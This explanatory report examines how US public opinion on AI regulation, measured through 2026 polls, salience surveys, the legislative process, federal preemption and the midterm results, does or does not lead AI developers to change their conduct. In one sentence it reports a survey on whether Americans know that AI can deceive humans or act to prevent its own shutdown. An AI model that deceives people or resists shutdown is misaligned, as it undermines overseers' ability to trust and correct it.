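# How public opinion on AI regulation translates into political influence on AI developers

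## From public opinion to AI developers: the steps and the terms

Public opinion on AI regulation is what citizens want their governments to do about AI: how strictly to supervise it, who should supervise it, and whether to slow it down. An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Public opinion has political influence on a developer only if the company acts differently because of it.

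*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely US voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. Later polls also show support for regulation. But by early December 2026, Congress had passed very little binding law aimed at AI developers. General criminal, consumer and liability law applies to them as it does to other businesses. The closest thing to a national rule on how they build their most advanced models is an accord that President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

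### The steps between a preference and a company's conduct

Powell (2004), in *The Quality of Democracy*, described a "chain of responsiveness" that runs from citizens' preferences through their electoral choices and the selection of policymakers to policymaking itself. He argued that the connection can fail at every stage, and his examples include control over information, incoherent party positions, bait-and-switch campaigning, executive decrees and corruption. Powell's chain ends with government policy, but for AI it needs another link because private companies train the models. It also needs to separate preferences from their effect on votes, because people can want a policy without basing their vote on it. The chain then has six links: a preference, its weight in the vote, the choice among candidates, the lawmaker's reading of voters, the law or the threat of one, and the developer's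 conduct.

A person has a preference when they want one AI policy more than the alternatives. Public opinion can fail to influence developers even at this step, if people have no settled view and pick an answer only because a pollster asked.

The salience of that preference is how much the issue counts in a person's vote or political activity, whichever side the person takes. Someone may favour strict AI rules but vote entirely on the price of groceries, in which case no candidate gains or loses anything from that person's opinion of AI. Salience is easy to confuse with support, but a question that splits the public evenly may decide many more votes than a proposal nearly everyone agrees with.

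A single vote has to express a voter's views on taxes, war, health care and AI together, which political scientists call issue bundling. Even when a voter cares a good deal about AI, the issue will not affect their choice if the candidates agree on it, avoid it, or differ more sharply on something else. In mid-September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, neither party had settled on a legislative plan for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Voters therefore could not choose between party programmes on AI. Some candidates did offer a clear position. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, centred his campaign on opposition to local data centre development and called for a pause on AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The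 New Congress* (2026).

Much of the organised money in elections enters at this step, often through super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In practice it buys advertisements for or against a candidate, which don't have to mention the issue its donors care about. These advertisements can affect who wins, and may also make sitting lawmakers cautious if they have seen a colleague attacked.

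After the election, the winners rely on polls, letters, meetings, donors and the press to work out what voters wanted, because ballots don't record voters' reasons. They will misjudge what the public wants if they misread that evidence or hear mostly from people who want something else.

The next step is legislation, or the threat of it. Most bills fail, many for reasons unrelated to public opinion. In September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he did not see AI legislation reaching a vote, citing a tight timetable and other priorities. That same week, a group of House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Disputes between committees can also stall bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)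 cited a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A proposed law can influence a company without being enacted, because a company that expects rules may change its practices to prevent or shape them. But the threat stops working once the company concludes that no bill will pass.

The outcome that matters is the developer's conduct, meaning what the company tests, discloses, delays or declines to release. A law can fail to change that conduct, for example because it demands only what companies already do or because no agency has the staff to check compliance. It would also be a mistake to credit the public with every change that does occur. The chief executives who signed the September accord may have had public opinion in mind, but they also had security incidents, competitors and the president to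 think about, and their signatures alone don't show which of these influenced them.

Some routes skip several of these links. In November 2026 voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count, making policy without relying on a candidate's promise. Where influence has to pass through every link, a moderate loss at each can leave very little at the end, so a weak effect on developers need not have a single cause.

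### Two explanations of the weak effect

Two explanations come up often, and they locate the trouble at different links.

The median voter model concerns the choice among candidates. It places voters on a line according to the policy they prefer, from no AI regulation at one end to the strictest at the other. The median voter is the person with half the electorate on either side. The model predicts that two candidates who both need a majority will move towards that person, so people far from the middle will get little of what they want. Applied to AI politics, the argument is that the people most worried about AI are near one end of the line, so politicians can safely ignore them. But if a large majority wants regulation, the median voter wants it too, and the model would seem to predict more regulation. Much depends on whether voters choose candidates for their AI policy or for their positions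 on a bundle of issues in which AI is a small part.

The other explanation is low individual efficacy, meaning that one person's political act has almost no effect on the outcome. A single vote rarely decides an election, and a single letter seldom changes a lawmaker's mind. If regulation makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others (free riding). By contrast, a costly rule falls directly on an AI developer, which can pay people to oppose it. This explanation applies more to salience and to political activity between elections than to the choice among candidates.

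Individual efficacy can mean either the effect an act has or the effect the person believes it has. Someone who underrates a call to a representative's office will not make it, however useful it would have been. The explanation is also incomplete, since millions of people vote and some of them join campaigns.

### Which worries count as AI safety concerns

Pollsters, politicians and reporters often use "concern about AI" for several worries that call for different laws. AI safety concerns are worries that advanced AI may cause large-scale harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Worries about jobs, children, energy bills or data centres are separate, though the same person may well hold all of them. A rule that makes data centres pay the full cost of their electricity may protect households from higher bills, but it doesn't make the models that run there easier to control.

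Polls and politicians often merge different concerns about AI. One exit poll in November 2026 asked voters about "AI and data centers" together, and more than half called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. A lawmaker could read that result as a mandate for safety tests on advanced models or as a demand for cheaper power, and could not tell from the answers which reading is right. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, one of the strongest advocates of AI regulation in Congress, told NPR that people worry about their jobs, their privacy, their children's mental well-being and the foundations of democracy. None of these is an AI safety concern in the strict sense. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), which reported these remarks, also reported that he wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, which is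 a response to a different fear.

Lawmakers' own proposals are easier to separate. Crowell & Moring sorted the AI agenda of the incoming Congress under headings that include data centres, the safety of frontier models (the most advanced ones), cybersecurity and workers' welfare. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 deals almost entirely with issues other than the risk of losing control of an AI system. According to the Associated Press, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans in using AI.

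It is unclear whether merging these worries helps or harms the cause of AI safety. Sanders and Schneier observed that opposition to data centres has drawn in both progressives and Trump supporters, and a broad coalition can pass laws that a narrow one cannot. But a politician can also satisfy a broad coalition with whichever of its demands is easiest to meet. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House framework, but that they may struggle to do so while convincing constituents that the legislation addresses all their concerns.

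### How a federal law passes, and what states do in the meantime

A US federal law begins as a bill in Congress. The House of Representatives, which has 435 members, passes bills by a simple majority. The 100-member Senate also passes bills by a simple majority, but senators can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate (the filibuster), and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Nominations and certain tax and spending bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement, but AI safety rules would normally have to meet it.

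Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president, who may sign it or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by then expires, so sponsors of bills still pending in December 2026 will have to reintroduce them in January.

State legislatures can act before Congress does, and several have passed AI laws. Lau and colleagues thought states may move faster than Congress after the midterms, in which Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. A strict rule in one large state may be enough to change the national practices of a developer that sells the same model everywhere.

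Federal law can undo this through preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), preemption can be express, where a statute or regulation explicitly says it overrides state law, or implied. A new federal AI law may therefore leave developers with fewer obligations than before, if it sets a weak national standard and removes stronger state ones. Voters who hear only that Congress has regulated AI cannot tell whether developers' obligations have increased or decreased.

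Most of the federal debate has involved a dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier, who oppose the order, pointed out that Congress had earlier rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation almost unanimously. The leading bipartisan safety bill in the House would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but its Democratic co-author is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. As of early December lawmakers had not agreed on whether to preempt state law.

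### The balance of power after November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, giving them full control for the first time since 2023, NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). According to Lau and colleagues, at the start of December Democrats led 56 to 44 in the Senate and by at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans, their largest midterm gain there since 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress sits in January 2027.

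These majorities are large, but they do not allow Democrats to legislate alone. If every senator votes and no Democrat defects, they need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto, they need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. Four Republican votes look attainable on AI, since several Republicans have proposed safety bills and members of both parties have just formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Overriding a veto would require many Republicans to break with the president.

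Trump favours light regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects that any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants a "light-touch approach", and he welcomes the restraint this imposes. Before the election Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* reports that on a visit to China in November he said he opposes "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology almost entirely good, though with "some bad elements". Senator Sanders told McQue that he thinks Trump may still be persuadable on AI safety because Trump changes his mind so often.

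A veto is also less of an obstacle when lawmakers attach a measure to a bill the president badly wants. In early December, after a scandal over the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Congress was considering doing this with limits on the sale of advanced computer chips to China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the annual defence bill because he wants the military spending it contains (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%. The measures would mainly govern who may buy the chips and chipmaking equipment, and would not regulate how American developers test or release models.

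## What people say they want from AI regulation

Most Americans think their government regulates AI too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. In it, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The share who said too little was 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans.

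Pollsters who worded the question differently also found majorities for stricter regulation. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April how strictly the country should regulate AI. Much more regulation was the choice of 48%, and 27% wanted somewhat more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

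In late September, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

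In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Eighty per cent thought regulation should protect the public interest before it promotes innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Other pollsters ask about particular policies. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC) briefs people on a proposal before asking whether they favour it. Its *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. In each of these states and districts, at least 75% favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI programs and enforce rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), deals more directly with the most advanced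 systems. AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

### Whether campaigning pollsters get different answers

The AI Policy Institute, which publishes polls on AI, wants more regulation. In *New Polling* (2026), it describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for AI oversight, and says it has a sister organisation that lobbies for this. The advocacy group Demand Progress also publishes polls. In its *National AI Toplines* (November 2025), 86% of likely voters said developers of advanced AI should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models.

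Annenberg, AP-NORC and the PPC do not campaign for AI rules, and a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox News poll. Their polls, like AIPI's, show public support for regulation. In early 2026 AIPI found that 81% of likely voters in competitive Senate states preferred guardrails to no regulation. The PPC found 75% to 83% support for a federal agency across the battlegrounds it polled.

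The polls also differ in how they choose respondents. Annenberg and AP-NORC use probability-based panels, which recruit members at random, and Fox News draws names at random from a national voter file. AIPI and the PPC use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer. A margin of error does not account for differences between volunteers and everyone else.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result | Democrats / Republicans | Source |
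|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults, probability panel | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, right amount 22%, too much 8% | 80% / 58% too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability panel | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% | 76% / 54% too fast | Labow |
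| Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters, online | Do you support stricter government regulation of AI? | Majority in both parties | 80% / 61% support | CNA |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults, online | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the world? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% | Not given | The Straits Times |
| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, voter file | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | Public interest 80%, innovation 19% | 83% / 77% public interest | Balara |
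| PPC, February 2026 | 2,509 adults, opt-in | Should there be a new federal agency to oversee AI? | Favour 80% | 85% / 79% favour | Program for Public Consultation |
| AIPI, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | Mandatory standards or no regulation? | Standards 78%, none 8% | 82% / 77% standards | AI Policy Institute |
| Demand Progress, 24–25 November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters, web panels | Minimum national safety standards before release, or should developers decide? | Standards 86%, developers 7% | 87% / 82% standards | Demand Progress |

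AIPI's description of partisan differences as "negligible" is accurate for its main safety items, where Democrats and Republicans are within six points of each other. Other polls found larger gaps: 22 points in both the Annenberg and AP-NORC polls, and 19 points in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. Sponsorship does not explain why the polls differ, because the PPC and Fox News also found small gaps. A likelier reason is that people judge the Trump administration when asked whether the government has done enough, but have less reason to think about who is in power when asked about a proposed agency.

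### How the wording changes the result

People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them. In AIPI's June survey, three agree-or-disagree statements about keeping AI under human control drew 82% to 86% agreement, while 62% to 78% of respondents chose the stricter side in the five forced choices about federal oversight. This is only a rough test of the effect of question format, since the items also differed in content. Three proposals that voters could support or oppose drew 59% to 71% support, no higher than the forced choices.

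The alternative a poll offers can matter more than the question's format. AIPI's "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and only 8% chose it. Opponents of regulation rarely argue for so little oversight. More people chose lighter oversight, with 22% preferring voluntary government review of the most capable models to required review, and 24% preferring company-led standards to government-led ones. Binding rules were still easily the more popular choice in both cases, but the share choosing the alternative was about three times the share that chose "no regulation."

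Support for a ban depended even more on the comparison. AIPI asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Someone who quotes only the first result could claim that most voters want to halt AI development, when most would rather have standards.

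#### Questions that name a cost

Regulation may be popular partly because people see no personal downside to it. David Byler of the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, which surveyed 2,527 registered voters in April 2025, said that a person with an ordinary job loses nothing if the government regulates AI. In Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, he added that AI's supporters would disagree because they think regulation stifles innovation.

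Several pollsters have therefore included a trade-off in the question. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice in September 2026 to get its 73% to 23% result, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

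Majorities of this size suggest that people will accept some drawbacks for the country in exchange for safety. None of the three questions mentioned drawbacks that a household would notice, such as higher prices or delayed medical treatment. People also want things that may conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most respondents wanted to slow AI development, very few wanted to stop it, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A forced choice shows which of these wishes people would put first, but not how much of a lead over China they would give up for a given gain in safety.

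#### Briefings with arguments from both sides

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Program for Public Consultation, examined whether support for a proposal holds up when people also hear arguments against it. The 1,202 adults surveyed read a briefing on AI, then considered a proposal to test, before general use, programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, such as whether to grant a loan or whom to hire. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides, before giving a final answer.

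Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, so many must have accepted both sides. In the first exchange, 83% were convinced that government has a duty to prevent harm and 60% that it should step in only after clear evidence of a problem, so at least 43% found both convincing. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

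This is good evidence that the usual objections do not reverse majority support, at least when people hear them alongside the replies. But the briefing may have raised support for the proposal by comparing the tests with those the government requires for new drugs. In a real campaign, the two sides would also have unequal time and money.

#### "Don't know" as an answer

Almost everyone in the PPC survey took a side. When pollsters make it easier to express doubt, a substantial share of people do so. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown in AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, which leaves about a third who were unsure or didn't answer. An AIPI poll from July 2023 found 56% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% against, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Part of the apparently large rise to the PPC's 80% for an agency in 2026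 could come from the briefing and the near absence of undecided respondents.

Pollsters also count uncertainty differently. When Pew Research Center (2026) does not offer "not sure" as an option, it groups telephone respondents who say they don't know with people who skip the question. A small "no answer" figure may therefore mean only that online respondents had no easy way to say they were unsure.

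### Wanting regulation and choosing a rule

Polls are more informative about whether people want more AI regulation than about which rules they want. Writing a rule means settling questions such as which companies it covers, what they must do, who checks that they comply and what happens if they don't.

Support for stricter AI regulation extends to people who are wary of regulating business in general. When Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate business too much or too little, 45% said too much and 44% said too little. When it asked the same about AI, 21% said too much and 68% said too little. Among Republicans, 61% feared too much regulation of business in general, but 62% feared too little regulation of AI.

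People who agree on a goal may disagree about how to reach it. In AIPI's survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, but the question did not specify how it would work. AIPI's report lists several possibilities, including licences for the specialised chips that train AI, powers to revoke access to a model already in use, and physical control of a data centre's electricity. These would impose different duties on different companies, and the 86% figure does not show which of them respondents would support.

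Polls on whether federal law should override state AI laws show how much the answer options can affect the result. In a November 2025 Demand Progress poll with two options, 52% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% said they should not. In a June 2026 AIPI poll with three options, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let states act until Congress passes federal legislation.

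AIPI concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority, at least for a time. But on the same question, 66% chose options in which states either have no authority or may lose it once Congress acts, so both sides of the preemption debate could claim a majority. Annenberg found more uncertainty when it asked in February and March which level of government should lead on AI regulation, with 52% choosing the federal government, 15% choosing the states and 33% not sure.

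Republicans seem more supportive of international AI rules when a survey describes a treaty's purpose than when it offers national independence as the alternative. In the PPC's national survey, 77% of respondents, including 78% of Republicans, favoured working with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. In AIPI's survey, 55% supported coordination with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. When Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, they split 51% to 49%, with about 6 in 10 Democrats choosing coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans choosing independence.

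### Trust in AI companies and in government

People have little faith in AI companies to regulate themselves. In the Demand Progress poll, 70% said they did not trust the companies to give safety enough priority, while 12% said they did. Distrust was higher among Democrats (78%) than Republicans (58%). In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The distrust dates back to at least July 2023, when 82% in an AIPI poll did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

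Voters can distrust AI companies and still think the companies should be responsible for making their products safe. When Fox News asked how much responsibility various institutions should have for regulating AI, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal, slightly more than the 51% who said the same of the federal government.

People don't trust the government much either. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. In the PPC's 2025 survey, the most convincing of the five arguments against government testing was that federal bureaucrats could insert their own bias into the tests, which convinced 69% of respondents. Most respondents supported government testing anyway, which suggests that they regard a flawed regulator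 as better than none. Opponents of a particular bill can also use the argument about bias, which works almost as well with Democrats as with Republicans.

### A seven-country experiment

A conjoint experiment can measure how much one feature of a policy matters when several vary at once. Respondents see two hypothetical proposals and choose one. Because the researchers assign the features at random, if respondents choose proposals with a given feature more often across many pairs, that feature caused the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

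Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- Objective: to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation.
- Mode: government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- Level: the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

The main measure, the marginal mean, is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over all the other features. If a feature made no difference, its marginal mean would be 50%. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, or about 56% to 44%. They also preferred government to firms, and international rules to national ones, but by only about a quarter as much.

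The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety when the two proposals had different objectives, because the objectives were the same in about 43% of pairs and could not affect those choices. If *p* is the share of the other pairs in which people chose the safety proposal, then 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, and *p* is about 0.61. When American pollsters ask people to choose between safety and speed, 73% to 80% choose safety, but they aren't asked to weigh anything else at the same time. The comparison is loose, since the experiment pools seven countries and about 39% of its participants failed a demanding attention check. Those who passed showed slightly stronger preferences.

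Respondents chose whichever proposal appeared first 56% of the time, which suggests that many had weak preferences. Position on the page mattered about as much as the difference between safety and innovation. Random assignment prevents this order effect from distorting the estimates.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Americans preferred government authorities to technology firms but had no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the even split in the Fox News poll. Left-right ideology made no significant difference to these choices. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety.

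British respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation. They averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale of agreement that AI needs regulation, compared with 5.4 in the United States and 5.3 across all seven countries. They also preferred rules from government authorities to rules from technology firms. The experiment did not distinguish between ministers and an independent regulator, a difference that may matter to people in Britain. Axios cited an early 2023 KPMG study in which only 45% of people there had confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

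None of the three settings was the development of advanced AI. Respondents who chose "people's safety" may have had wrongful arrests or unfair dismissal in mind, and the experiment cannot show how they would judge a rule meant to prevent loss of control of AI.

### How settled these opinions are

Polls have found majority support for slowing or regulating AI for years. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 68% of adults said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both of its 2026 surveys, the share who saw too little regulation went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. Majorities of both parties' supporters favour more regulation in almost all of these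 polls, whether or not the pollster campaigns for it.

The public may know less about AI than these majorities suggest. In the PPC's 2025 survey, 35% of respondents had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI programs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what Americans know about AI's abilities. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

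Familiarity with the law is uneven in Europe as well. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate, yet people who were less interested in the subject tended to know less about those rules.

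In the seven-country study, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, so more information would not necessarily weaken support. Experience using AI may weaken it slightly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

Polls differ on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. AIPI found that 41% of likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Older voters in the Fox News poll also saw regulation as more urgent. But AP-NORC found that adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those 60 or older. Both patterns could be real, because the questions differed and AP-NORC interviewed all adults while the other two polls interviewed voters.

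A member of Congress can be fairly confident that most constituents in either party would welcome binding safety standards for advanced AI. The polls are much less useful for deciding a bill's details, such as whether federal standards should replace stricter state ones or how much delay a safety test may cause.

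## How much AI weighs in people's votes

Few voters put AI first when deciding how to vote, even though many see grave dangers in it. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a New York Times and Siena University poll that same month, less than 1% of voters said AI and data centres were the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress (Cato Institute, 2026).

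Estimates of AI's salience, its weight in people's votes, ranged from below 1% to 56% in 2026, mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

### Ways of measuring salience

An open question is the strictest test. The interviewer asks for the most important problem facing the country, people answer in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into categories. This shows what comes to mind without a prompt but misses whatever comes second. It can also miss concern about AI, because someone who fears that AI will take their job may answer "jobs", which the pollster will probably count under the economy.

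Other pollsters have people pick one issue from a list. The list reminds them of issues they might have forgotten, but because they can choose only one, an issue could be every voter's second priority and still get no responses. Newer concerns therefore have to compete with the economy. When Fox News asked voters in April for the most important issue facing the country, 43% cited inflation or the economy, and another 41% cited political leadership and corruption, the war with Iran, political divisions or immigration, according to Fox News' *Economic gloom, Trump ratings signal tough GOP midterm path* (2026). Everything else made up the remaining 16%, and AI was not among the leading answers.

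Issues don't compete with one another when voters rate each one separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their midterm vote, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. The rating therefore shows that AI is among a voter's serious concerns, but not whether it would outweigh any of the others.

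In paired comparisons, people see two issues at a time and choose the one that matters more to them. A list of 39 issues makes 741 pairs, so each person judges only a few, and the pollster combines everyone's choices into a ranking. This method forces people to make trade-offs but still captures their second and third priorities. However, the ranking doesn't show how much more one issue matters than another. Two neighbouring issues may be almost tied, while the top issue may matter far more than the second.

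Exit pollsters can also ask whether an issue was a factor in a person's vote, which produces high figures for almost every issue. In November 2026, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

Polls that ask whether an issue is a factor in people's votes can overstate its importance for several reasons. Voters can call one issue a factor without giving up another. The pollster has already named the issue, and some people may not want to admit that they ignored something that sounds serious. People who have settled on a candidate can cite any issue on which they agree with that candidate, including one they never considered when choosing. "Factor" can mean either a reason that decided the vote or one that only confirmed it. News reports often raise the figure further by adding the "crucial"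 and "major" answers together.

Questions about hypothetical candidates have a similar problem, because they show which position is more popular but not how many votes depend on it. In a Quinnipiac University poll released around the end of September, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Loyal Democrats and Republicans could truthfully give this answer even if they would never switch parties over AI.

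### The 2026 readings side by side

Early in 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which tests how political messages affect support for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, according to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that it had by then passed guns, climate change and abortion. In the November exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

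| Pollster and date | What voters judged | Result for AI | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, early 2026 | Importance of 39 issues | 29th, with the largest rise in a year | Ahead of guns, climate change and abortion | Blue Rose Research; Gizmodo |
| Fox News, April | Most important issue facing the country | Not among the leading answers | Inflation 26%, the economy generally 17% | Fox News |
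| Pew, 28 September–4 October | Importance of 16 issues, each rated separately | Very important to 44%, 11th | The economy 84% | Pew Research Center |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding the vote for Congress | AI and data centres under 1% | Not given | Cato Institute |
| Gallup, 2026 | Ranking of 11 issues | AI and data centres 10th | Only climate change ranked lower | Cato Institute |
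| Exit poll, November | Factors in the vote for Congress, each rated separately | Crucial 23%, major 33% | Corruption and the cost of living about 90% each, crucial or major | Nazzaro and Frazin; CBS News |

The same electorate could easily produce all of these results. A voter might worry most about prices, but also about corruption, health care and a data centre planned nearby. That voter could be among Pew's 44% and the exit poll's 56%, but not among the less than 1% who put AI first.

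The polls are more consistent on AI's rank among issues than on the percentages. AI ranked below 67% of the other issues on Pew's list, 74% on Blue Rose's and 90% on Gallup's. It ranked lowest in Gallup's survey partly because Gallup's list is short, and short lists tend to contain only major issues. The exit poll's percentages were high, but AI still came last among the factors in several of the state results that NBC published, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living, according to the Cato Institute.

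Pew interviewed registered voters, while the exit pollsters interviewed people who had voted or were about to, so the difference between 44% and 56% in the table does not show that AI became more important to voters in October. Blue Rose did find that AI's importance rose over time, but it started near the bottom and could still be a minor issue even after a large rise.

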